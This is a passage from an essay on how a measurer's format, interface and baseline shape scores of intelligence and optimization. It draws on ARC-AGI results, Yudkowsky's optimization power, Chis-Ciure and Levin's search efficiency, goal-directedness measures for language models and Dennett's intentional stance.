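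The solvers also had to state their rule in words, and the researchers judged whether it matched the idea behind the puzzle. When o3 worked from text with Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the idea or did not fit the examples. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Nobody looking at the picture could have come up with it, because the colour numbers were an arbitrary code.

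When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles are in text and underestimates it when they are in pictures.

Beger and colleagues judge solvers' rules against the puzzle-writers' own concepts, so a solver who shares those concepts is bound to do better. They accept this, and do not call the unintended rules incorrect. Renumbering the colours would be a more neutral check, because a rule about shapes would still work but a rule about digits would fail, whatever the measurer thinks of it. The team's preliminary experiments suggest that models depend on the standard numbering in ARC's first two versions. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts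 if they had to work from the digits.

A third option is to describe the pictures in words. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each picture separately, then solve the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. The model saw only one picture at a time while writing the descriptions, so they could not reveal the rule that connects the pictures. On Mini-ARC, which uses smaller grids, this method raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 8.05% to 20.13%.

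In another set of puzzles, ACRE, the solver must work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model than GPT-4o, scored 22% from the pictures alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. It scored 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions, while GPT-4o scored 93% from the pictures. GPT-4o's descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the two models' scores from the pictures.

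Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of the failures they inspected to perception. That figure is probably too high as a measure of the format's effect, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid might also have failed to find the rule. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. So reasoning errors replaced about half of the perception errors that the descriptions removed. The researchers also told the model to describe the kinds of objects, colours and shapes that people notice, and deciding what counts as an object may be part of solving the puzzle.

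*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a separate objection to ARC as a test of abstraction in general. ARC's puzzles mostly require visual and spatial abstraction, whereas science and mathematics depend on categories whose members may look nothing alike. Presenting the puzzles in the best format for a system would not remove this limitation.

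### What a player may remember

ARC's newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

The gap narrowed within months, but the amount depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter. The best entry in the year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

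The human figure of 100% means that people solved every game, not that each person solved them all. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model could think. At the low setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model,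 GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI made a similar change.

Human players remember what they were just thinking, so game designers have no reason to plan for players who don't. Someone who saw only Sol's score of 7.8% might have blamed its reasoning for a memory failure that the harness caused.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all users but rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. This rule is reasonable because it lets a model keep its own reasoning without giving it hints.

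ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Astra also partly made up for an unfamiliar format by inventing its own. In its notes, it converted the game screens into a compact code that recorded positions, mechanisms and planned moves. A system that can translate the measurer's format should depend less on that format. However, the large difference between the harnesses shows that translation did not fully compensate for the lost reasoning.

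### Failures with another cause

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure on a test as a lack of the ability it is meant to measure. This mistake overlooks auxiliary factors, which affect the result without being part of the ability. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but fail to remove a mark it sees on its body because it doesn't care about the mark. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed at once with pen and paper.

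One kind of auxiliary factor is an extra demand made by the task. To test whether a language model has learned English grammar, a researcher can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better, or check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that comparing the probabilities often gives better results. A model may have learned the grammar without being good at answering questions about it, just as many fluent speakers can't explain the rules of their language.

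The demands may also differ between the groups being compared. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researcher allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A measurer who stopped the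 model after the first few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

The third factor is interference inside the model. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, can learn a general method while still holding answers memorised earlier in training. These memorised answers interfere with the general method on new problems until further training removes them.

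Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers often ask whether a language model's success is genuine but seldom ask the same about its failures. They describe a separate bias, the habit of dismissing a success because the model's method isn't human.

A model's defenders could explain away any failure by naming another side demand, and it can be hard to decide whether they are right, as one dispute shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or exceed average human performance on letter analogies, such as finding the change that turns one group of letters into another and applying it to a new group. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without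 a tool for running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as reasoning by analogy. If it includes keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order, the failure counts against the model; otherwise, counting is a side demand of the task. Once the researchers agree on this, they can test whether trouble with counting explains the failure. They can give the model the position of every letter and see whether it now solves the analogies, and they can separately ask it only to count positions in the scrambled alphabet. If it fails at counting alone but solves the analogies when given the positions, the explanation holds. If it still fails the analogies with the positions supplied, the model's defenders need another explanation.

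Experiments with animals allow the same kind of check. Gibbons had done poorly in tests where they had to pull in food with strings lying on a flat surface. The primatologist Benjamin Beck suspected that this was because their long, hooked fingers, which suit swinging from branches, are clumsy at picking things up from the ground. In 1967 he raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem. The earlier apparatus had suited animals whose hands work more like the experimenters' own.

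### Searching for a way to test an unknown system

Beck knew what gibbons' hands are like and that gibbons want food. A measurer who meets an unfamiliar system may know neither how it acts nor what it wants. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo examined what it would take to build a universal test, one that works for people, animals, plants, machines or groups of any of these. In such a test, the task stays the same and the measurer adapts the interface to each subject.

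A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Its translation should be reversible, so that the original task can be recovered exactly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that an interface must also limit how much work the translation takes, because a reversible translation can still hide the task. Encryption, for example, is reversible with the key, but an encrypted puzzle is useless to a solver who doesn't have it.

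Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had already seen people and simple learning programs take the same prototype test through different interfaces. The people saw graphics and would have scored much worse with the raw string of characters, but they still did not clearly beat the programs. The researchers concluded that the test did not measure intelligence properly, so fixing the interface does not make up for a poor choice of tasks.

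The measurer also has to choose how long the subject can see a question and how long it has to respond. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, a time in which many people struggle to locate even one. A plant may need far longer than a chimpanzee or a person. The test can start fast and slow down if the subject does badly. Starting slowly would be less practical, because a single trial might take an extremely long time.

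Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define the universal score as the best result over all the settings:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim (τ → ∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ)

Here π is the subject and M is the set of tasks. Θ is the set of possible settings for speed and resolution (level of detail), and θ is one of those settings. Υ is the score on an ordinary test lasting time τ. In practice, the measurer tries a task with one setting, records the result and uses it to choose what to try next.

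This still assumes that the measurer knows how to reach the subject and how to reward it. In harder cases, they must also find a channel, such as sound, touch or a chemical signal. If they don't know what the subject wants, they must infer it from its habits and what it resists. In the hardest case, they don't know whether there is a subject. The subject may also be a group, such as a swarm, whose members show little intelligence individually. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes measuring all such systems together as colossally difficult, and says that simple adaptations of cognitive science experiments will fail if applied directly to AI.

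The formula helps to explain why a subject would score lower when the measurer is very different from it. A measurer who has tried only some of the settings may have missed the best one, so the true maximum is at least as high as the best result so far. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore expect the test to underestimate intelligence, and say this has happened for many years with animals and other human cultures. A measurer who shares the subject's way of perceiving and acting would probably find a good setting sooner. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that people may overrate a machine because it looks human, but consider this less frequent.

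A long search for the right interface can also raise the score, because the subject may learn from the trials. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the right sequence of inputs can make any universal computer behave as intelligently as one likes. A measurer who spends years searching may end up teaching the ability they meant to measure. They can avoid this with some artificial systems by resetting the system before every trial, but they can't reset an animal's memory.

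Even if the measurer resets the subject between interfaces, luck can inflate the best score. The formula assumes unlimited testing at each setting, but real tests are short, so their scores depend partly on luck. A subject that guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the measurer tries 100 interfaces and resets the subject each time, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will produce such a score. Reporting the best result would make guessing look like an ability. The measurer can correct for this by using one set of tasks to choose the interface and new tasks to measure the score.

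### Does the measurer have to resemble the system?

The search for the best interface could take decades, and the measurer might never know whether they had found it. In *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents*, Serge Dolgikh's case for a cognitively close measurer depends on what he means by general intelligence.

In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) defines general intelligence relative to an agent's sensory scope, the range of situations it can sense and respond to. A generally intelligent agent responds differently to different situations, builds complex responses from simpler ones, and succeeds fairly evenly across its scope.

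If a measurer knows nothing about how an agent's success in one situation relates to its success in another, the agent could fail in any untested situation. The measurer would then have to test every situation to prove that the agent succeeds everywhere. A measurer who knows that the agent treats all ladders alike can test one ladder and draw conclusions about the rest, which can save a great deal of testing.

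But it isn't always necessary. About 400 randomly chosen situations are enough to estimate an agent's average success to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether its scope contains a million situations or a trillion. The measurer needs to be able to draw situations from the scope and recognise success, but doesn't have to think like the agent. A tournament organiser can rank chess engines by their results without understanding their moves. Legg and Veness likewise ranked their agents by adding up rewards in randomly generated programs.

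Evenness is harder to measure. If an agent fails in only one situation out of 10,000, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of missing it. Someone who knew where to look would find the weakness much sooner. That knowledge might come from thinking like the agent, but also from records of past failures or from studying how the agent works.

The way a measurer presents tasks can also affect a test of evenness. In 2024 Dolgikh suggested checking whether a system still succeeds when the input changes slightly. In an informal trial, he gave a GPT model a question comparing the sizes of three made-up things, with the sentences run together and no punctuation, and the model could not make sense of it. He considered this change slight because people easily cope with distorted speech and writing. But whether a change is slight depends on the reader. Replacing colours with digits makes an ARC puzzle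 much harder for a person but may hardly affect a program.

Dolgikh's later version, *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence*, states the requirement in terms of information. The measurer and the agent must overlap enough in what they can sense and how they interpret it. This is easier to defend, because a measurer can't score an agent without observing its situations and knowing when it has succeeded. The framework also gives only a partial ordering of agents, so some pairs have no ranking. For example, one agent may succeed almost everywhere in a small scope while another succeeds less evenly in a larger one, and more overlap with the measurer would not settle which is more intelligent.

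A measurer that represents the world much as the agent does can also miss the agent's failures. Suppose both confuse red with green. The measurer is unlikely to include a task that depends on telling them apart, and if it did, it might mark a wrong answer as correct. To the measurer, the agent would seem to succeed evenly across tasks, and its score would be too high.

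## Setting the baseline against which success is counted

A pupil who scores 25% on a test with four options per question has probably learned nothing, because guessing gives the same result. To credit a success to an agent's intelligence, a measurer needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Nearly everyone accepts guessing as the baseline for a multiple-choice test. For a chess game or a tidy room, measurers must supply their own, and they may build it from the same routines the agent uses.

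### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's optimization power, which he defines in *Measuring Optimization Power*, makes the role of the baseline explicit. The measurer first ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The next step is to find the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

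Suppose the baseline makes 1,024 outcomes equally likely. An agent that achieves the best one scores 10 bits, because that outcome has a baseline probability of 1/1,024. An agent that achieves the second-best scores 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. But if the baseline gives the best outcome a probability of one half, an agent that achieves it scores only 1 bit.

The score reflects how surprised the measurer would be by the outcome if no optimizer were at work. People tend to use their own abilities as the baseline, which is why, in Yudkowsky's view, the string of identical bits looked trivial to Toby. Yudkowsky thinks the same habit is one reason many people said AI had made no progress. They compared machines' solutions with ones that were obvious to them, so a machine that fell short seemed stupid even if it did far better than chance.

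Optimization power differs from intelligence, which Yudkowsky defines as efficient optimization across domains. Luck and resources also raise measured optimization power. Someone who happens to know the password to a large abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, without being more intelligent than him.

### One agent, two baselines

The baseline could affect measured generality. In an invented example, an agent works on chess, route planning, translation and protein design. One measurer uses a neutral baseline, such as random choice, under which the agent's outcome in each domain has a probability of 1/1,024. A second measurer knows the agent's routines for the first three domains, regards them as the ordinary way to do those tasks, and expects them to do at least as well as the agent half the time.

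| Domain | Bits from the neutral baseline | Bits from the second measurer's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10 | 1 |
| Route planning | 10 | 1 |
| Translation | 10 | 1 |
| Protein design | 10 | 10 |
| Domains with at least 5 bits | 4 | 1 |

If a domain counts only when the agent earns at least 5 bits there, its generality falls from four domains to one. The two measurers agree about everything the agent did, but the first sees a generalist and the second sees a specialist in proteins.

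The fall depends on several assumptions. The second measurer has to put the routines into the baseline. A measurer can understand exactly how the agent plays chess and still compare it with random moves. The routines also have to match the agent often. If they matched it only once in 64 attempts, the agent would earn 6 bits and still pass the threshold. The result also depends on the threshold, since one below 1 bit would leave all four domains in the count.

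The measurer must also know some of the routines but not all of them. If the baseline included all four, the agent would earn 1 bit in each domain. No domain would pass the threshold, but the agent's success would be as even as before. A familiar baseline can also make an uneven agent look even. Suppose an agent earns 19 bits in each of three domains and 10 in the fourth. If the measurer's own routines account for 9 bits in each of the first three, the agent is left with 10 bits in each of the four.

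Whether the second measurer is biased depends on the purpose of the score. A company that already owns software with the three routines may want to know what the agent would add, and the figures 1, 1, 1 and 10 are well suited to that. Someone who wants to know how many kinds of problem the agent can handle by itself needs a baseline without the routines.

### Taking the agent out of the baseline

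Leaving the agent's routines out may be harder than it sounds. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, makes this objection using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Suppose the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. A driver who turned at random would arrive once in 59,049 trips on average, so the friend scores nearly 16 bits.

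But Yudkowsky expects to arrive whichever exit his friend takes next, so he doesn't believe that the friend turns at random. If he is 99% sure of arriving and uses his real expectations as the baseline, the friend scores about 0.015 bits.

To get the 16 bits, Yudkowsky must forget that his friend can navigate while remembering the streets, the car and the airport. Demski accepts that it is often clear how to do this, but doubts that it is clear in general. Any procedure would have to separate the agent from the rest of the world before removing it, so it would probably need a way to detect agents, which is part of what the measure was meant to provide.

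Alex Altair, who studies optimization, replied that people do this kind of subtraction all the time and get meaningful results. When he admires a friend's competence, he can imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation and compare the two. He also suggested comparing what happened with an average over all the ways the whole system could have developed. The agent's actual path is part of that average, but the other paths far outweigh it, so nobody has to remove the agent. This still requires a weight for each path, which Altair accepts because he thinks optimization has meaning only relative to some other expectation.

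Altair is probably right about what people do, but his typical person already has many human routines. An agent measured against that baseline gets little credit for reading a map or understanding a sentence. An agent that navigates in an unfamiliar way would get more credit for reaching the same place if the measurer assumed that a typical person could not have done it.

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) had a similar argument. Garrett Baker found it strange that learning how an agent works should make its results objectively less optimized, or that people who write an optimization algorithm should stop regarding it as one. Another reader answered that this knowledge only makes the results less surprising to the person who has it. The score depends on how surprising the results would be if there were no optimizer.

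Suppose a robot tidies a room, and its owner believes the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. The robot then scores 11 bits. Even if the owner built the robot and was certain it would succeed, the score would be the same, because the baseline describes the room without the robot. The score would be higher if the owner were more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy.

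The owner could even run an experiment instead of imagining a different world. They could put the robot in a messy room and record the result, then set up the same mess and record what happens without the robot. This answers much of Demski's objection when the agent is a separate object that someone can remove. Someone must still decide what, if anything, replaces it, because the robot's score would differ depending on whether it is compared with no robot, a robot that moves at random or last year's model.

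The number of trials also limits how high a score an experiment can support. If the room stays untidy in all of 1,000 trials without the robot, the owner can be 95% confident that the chance of a tidy room is below about 0.3%, which supports a score of at least 8.4 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take about 6,100 trials, and 20 bits about three million. A score higher than the trials can support has to rest on the measurer's own model of what would have happened without the robot.

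One reader therefore thought the entire problem was finding the right default. Getting a taco, for example, is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measurer who can say how much less likely a taco is in the desert has mostly measured how hard it is to get one.

### Asking whether the measurer would copy the agent

In *Vingean Agency* (2022), Demski describes a kind of agency that depends on the observer's ignorance. He names it after Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. In his example, Bob can't predict what Alice will do, but he expects her plan to be at least as good as any he could think of. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice, she no longer has this kind of agency from his point of view. Demski says optimization power is arguably one way to make this idea precise.

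He later proposed a definition that does not require anyone to imagine the world without the agent. Alice endorses Bob's belief about X if she would adopt it on learning what it is:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

For example, Bob sees how a coin landed but Alice doesn't. If Alice learns that Bob is certain it landed heads, she becomes certain too, so she endorses his belief. Demski extends the definition to choices. Alice endorses Bob's choice as a way of pursuing a goal if she would make the same choice on learning of it, supposing she had that goal. She then sees Bob as an agent. The baseline is what Alice believes, including what she believes about Bob.

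The coin can also show what happens when Alice and Bob know the same things. Assume that Alice knows who has looked at it.

| Who has seen the coin | Does Alice endorse Bob's belief? | What she learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Nothing |
| Only Bob | Yes | 1 bit |
| Both | Yes | Nothing |
| Only Alice | No | Nothing |

When both have seen the coin, or neither has, Bob's belief matches Alice's, so she endorses it automatically. If she instead used her own expectations as the baseline, Bob would lose nearly all his optimization power by sharing her knowledge. But an automatic endorsement is poor evidence of intelligence, because Alice would also endorse Bob's mistake if they both misread a worn coin in the same way.

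Bob loses Alice's endorsement when she knows more than he does. One reader observed that a strong chess player would not endorse a weaker player's moves, even if a beginner would. Altair objected that children are clearly agents, even though he does everything better than they do.

Demski answered that children often do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals. When they don't, the adult can judge from a more limited viewpoint, with less time, memory or information. He does the same with ants. He knows how the ants in his house find food, so they have very little agency from his usual viewpoint. But he can ignore the mechanism and think of them as creatures that find food, which takes less effort. Another reader added that the comparison depends on which actions are available. An adult can pick up an object more easily than a child, but would probably do worse if they had to choose the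 angle of every joint.

A limited viewpoint solves the problem of the child and the weak chess player, but the measurer must choose the limits. A grandmaster who allows herself five seconds per move might endorse few of a club player's moves, but she might endorse most of them if she imagines knowing only the rules. Her assessment then depends as much on the limits she chooses as on how the club player plays.

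Endorsement is also yes or no, while a score needs degrees. Demski suggested ranking one agent above another if Alice would still copy the first agent's choice after hearing the second's. He expected the ranking to be transitive, so that if Dana ranks above Ed and Ed above Fay, Dana also ranks above Fay. A reader found a counterexample in which Dana and Ed each try to report a hidden coin toss. Dana is right 99% of the time and Ed 75%. Fay knows nothing about the coin, but she raises a flag whenever Dana is wrong.

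Alice copies Dana even after hearing Ed, because Dana is more reliable. She copies Ed even after seeing Fay's signal, because the signal tells her nothing about the coin or about Ed. But she does not always copy Dana after seeing Fay's signal, because when the flag is up she does the opposite of what Dana reports. This method therefore can't put every group of agents in order, even when Alice's beliefs are all correct.

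### Random search as a baseline

A measurer could try to keep familiar routines out of the baseline by comparing every agent with chance, but chance can be defined in more than one way. One reader who discussed optimization power imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button is an enormous achievement if the baseline is a world drawn at random from all possible worlds, but it is worth 1 bit if the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random.

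Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), use a baseline of the second kind. They want to compare organisms as different as amoebas and vertebrates without assuming that intelligence requires a brain, and they choose chance because it favours no species. Their measure, search efficiency, is

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the organism's search)

Each extra point means the organism is ten times as efficient relative to chance. The random searcher must have the same possible moves, physical limits and costs as the organism.

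The first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food. It covers ten times its own length in about 100 seconds. A cell moving at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random movement halves the random time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. Under either formula, the amoeba is roughly a hundred times as efficient as chance.

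Their second example is much less stable. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* within three days. Worms left in the solution grow new heads that tolerate it by day 37. About 2,700 genes change activity in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

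Nobody has measured how many genes have to change together. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different scores to the same worm:

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9 |
| 10 | about 21 |
| 20 | about 44 |

The baseline also contains part of the worm's solution. The random searcher picks from the 2,700 genes that the adapted worms had changed, so it starts with a shortlist derived from the worms' success. If it had to pick ten from all 138,026 gene sequences in the study, K would be about 38. Supplying the shortlist lowers the worm's score by 17 points, just as including the agent's routines in the baseline lowered the agent's scores for chess, route planning and translation.

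Chis-Ciure and Levin chose the shorter list to avoid exaggerating the worm's intelligence, but another of their assumptions tends to exaggerate it. Their random searcher gets no benefit from a partly correct combination. If each of the ten changes helped a little on its own, 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 single changes within one 30-hour cycle, and a searcher that kept the helpful ones might match or beat the worm's 37 days. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the random search. In their example of a brain circuit with 10,000 neurons, the random search could be over connection strengths, firing rates or entire sequences of signals, and each choice changes the size of the search space by orders of magnitude.

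Random baselines are easier to apply when an experimenter has built the whole environment. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build towers from simulated blocks. They wanted to know how fully a model uses its abilities when it pursues a goal, which is a narrower question than how intelligent it is. Their score compares the model's result with random actions at one end and full use of its abilities at the other:

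GD = (model's result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking inaccurate measurements of their heights. The researchers also separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, and used its errors to simulate the tower it should be able to build. Most of the eight models fell short of a full score of 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

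Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. Suppose a model's abilities should allow it to reach 17.4 cm, but it reaches 16.8 cm. Its score is its gain over the random baseline divided by the gain it should be able to make, which is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. Another measurer might think that any sensible builder would measure each block once, and use the height reached by that routine as the baseline. If that height were 17 cm, the same model would score −0.5. Yudkowsky explains in this way why a machine that performs well above chance can seem stupid.

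The top of the scale also depends on the measurer. If the separate test uses a format that suits the model badly, it will underestimate the model's abilities. The expected tower will then be too low, and the model will seem to be using its abilities more fully than it is. Everitt and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged those abilities, but an error too small to push the score above 1 could go unnoticed.

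### The limits of a better formula

Another weakness of optimization power is that it depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One agent always gets the outcome worth 3. Another gets the worst outcome half the time and the best the other half, so its average utility is only 2. Yet the second agent has the higher average optimization power, at 0.79 bits compared with 0.58 for the first.

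A follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* in August 2023 looked for a formula that takes utilities into account. It listed six requirements. The score should vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should not change the score, and neither should adding the same amount to each, since neither step changes what the agent prefers. An agent that leaves expected utility unchanged should get zero, and a higher expected utility should always earn a higher score. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two plans should get the average of the plans' scores.

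The follow-up proved that any score with all six properties is just expected utility in disguise. It counts the improvement over the default in some chosen unit, for example

score = (expected utility with the agent − expected utility by default) / (utility gap between two reference outcomes)

A measure is still technically possible, because the formula meets all six requirements. But the aim was to find something like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which gave people a new way to think about probabilities. The theorem is fairly strong evidence that no measure that meets the six requirements can offer more insight than expected utility does.

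The free choice of unit matters when a measurer compares different tasks. Suppose an agent raises an exam mark from 40 to 70 and cuts a journey from 60 minutes to 45. In units of 100 marks and 60 minutes, the improvements are roughly equal, at 0.30 and 0.25. The theorem also allows units of 30 marks and 5 minutes, which make the improvements 1 and 3.

Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up the averaging requirement and keeps the other five. It credits an agent with the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.74 bits if the measurer's default is 50%, but 0.06 bits if the default is 80%. The measure avoids the mistake with the three outcomes, but a measurer who expects more by default still gives the agent less credit.

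### How finely to divide the options

A measurer who uses chance as the baseline must still list the options. If the list contains one physically possible option and 1,023 impossible ones, all weighted equally, then anything that obeys the laws of physics scores 10 bits. Nobody would make that list on purpose, but ordinary lists can differ in less obvious ways.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The mouse's score reflects how much better an observer can predict its moves by assuming that it has a goal than by assuming that it moves at random. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the observer lists four directions instead of two, the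 perfect mouse's score rises to 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, even though the mouse may behave exactly as before.

An observer with a detailed vocabulary for an agent's actions will therefore tend to find more options and give a higher score for choosing well among them. For example, someone who knows a game well may see dozens of reasonable moves where a newcomer sees three or four. This familiarity raises the score, but it lowers the score if the observer also expects the agent to find the good moves.

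The measurer also has to decide what counts as one success. As *Measuring Optimization Power* points out, Deep Blue's programmers could see the program as one piece of work, whereas Deep Blue had to find good moves in each game separately. If Deep Blue scores 10 bits in each of a hundred games, the measurer can report a total of 1,000 bits or an average of 10. A measurer who sees all the games as products of one program might give them no more credit together than the program itself deserves.

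Chis-Ciure and Levin see an advantage in measures that require people to state such choices openly. A measurer could fix the list of options and the unit of success before seeing the agent, then publish scores against a random baseline and a more familiar one. In the example with four domains, the scores would be 10, 10, 10 and 10 against the random baseline, and 1, 1, 1 and 10 against the familiar one. Readers could then see that the second measurer already expected success in the first three domains.

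## Deciding whether the system is an agent or a known mechanism

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and so does a person who gets up to adjust the heating. Most people would say that the person wants a warm room, while the thermostat just switches on and off. In the last section of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing suggested that such judgements depend partly on what the observer knows. People are not tempted to see intelligence in something if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have no plan. So one person may consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules it follows.

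Turing then described a small experiment with a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. It involves three people. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a paper machine that plays passable chess. C plays against either A or the machine, with the opponent in another room. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he was playing, and said he had done a less tidy version himself.

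This tests whether written rules can pass for a weak player. It does not test Turing's remark about finding out the rules, because C never learns them. Testing that remark would require a second group of players who read the rules first. They would probably identify the machine more often, since they could check its moves against the rules, so the experimenter would also have to ask how intelligent they thought it was.

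### Predicting by physics and predicting by goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the object is made of. One who takes the design stance assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do, as people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. One who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In a typical chess position, the intentional stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

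An observer can apply the intentional stance to almost anything by choosing beliefs and desires that fit its behavior. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as an agent gives no predictions that people didn't already have. But this seems to make agency depend on how much the observer already knows.

Robert Nozick raised this problem by imagining Martians who understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They see Wall Street as a mass of moving particles and can calculate closing prices days in advance. If the Martians can predict what people do without attributing beliefs and desires to them, perhaps people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

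Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see what all those movements have in common. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after they overhear a woman on the phone. Her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the journey, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

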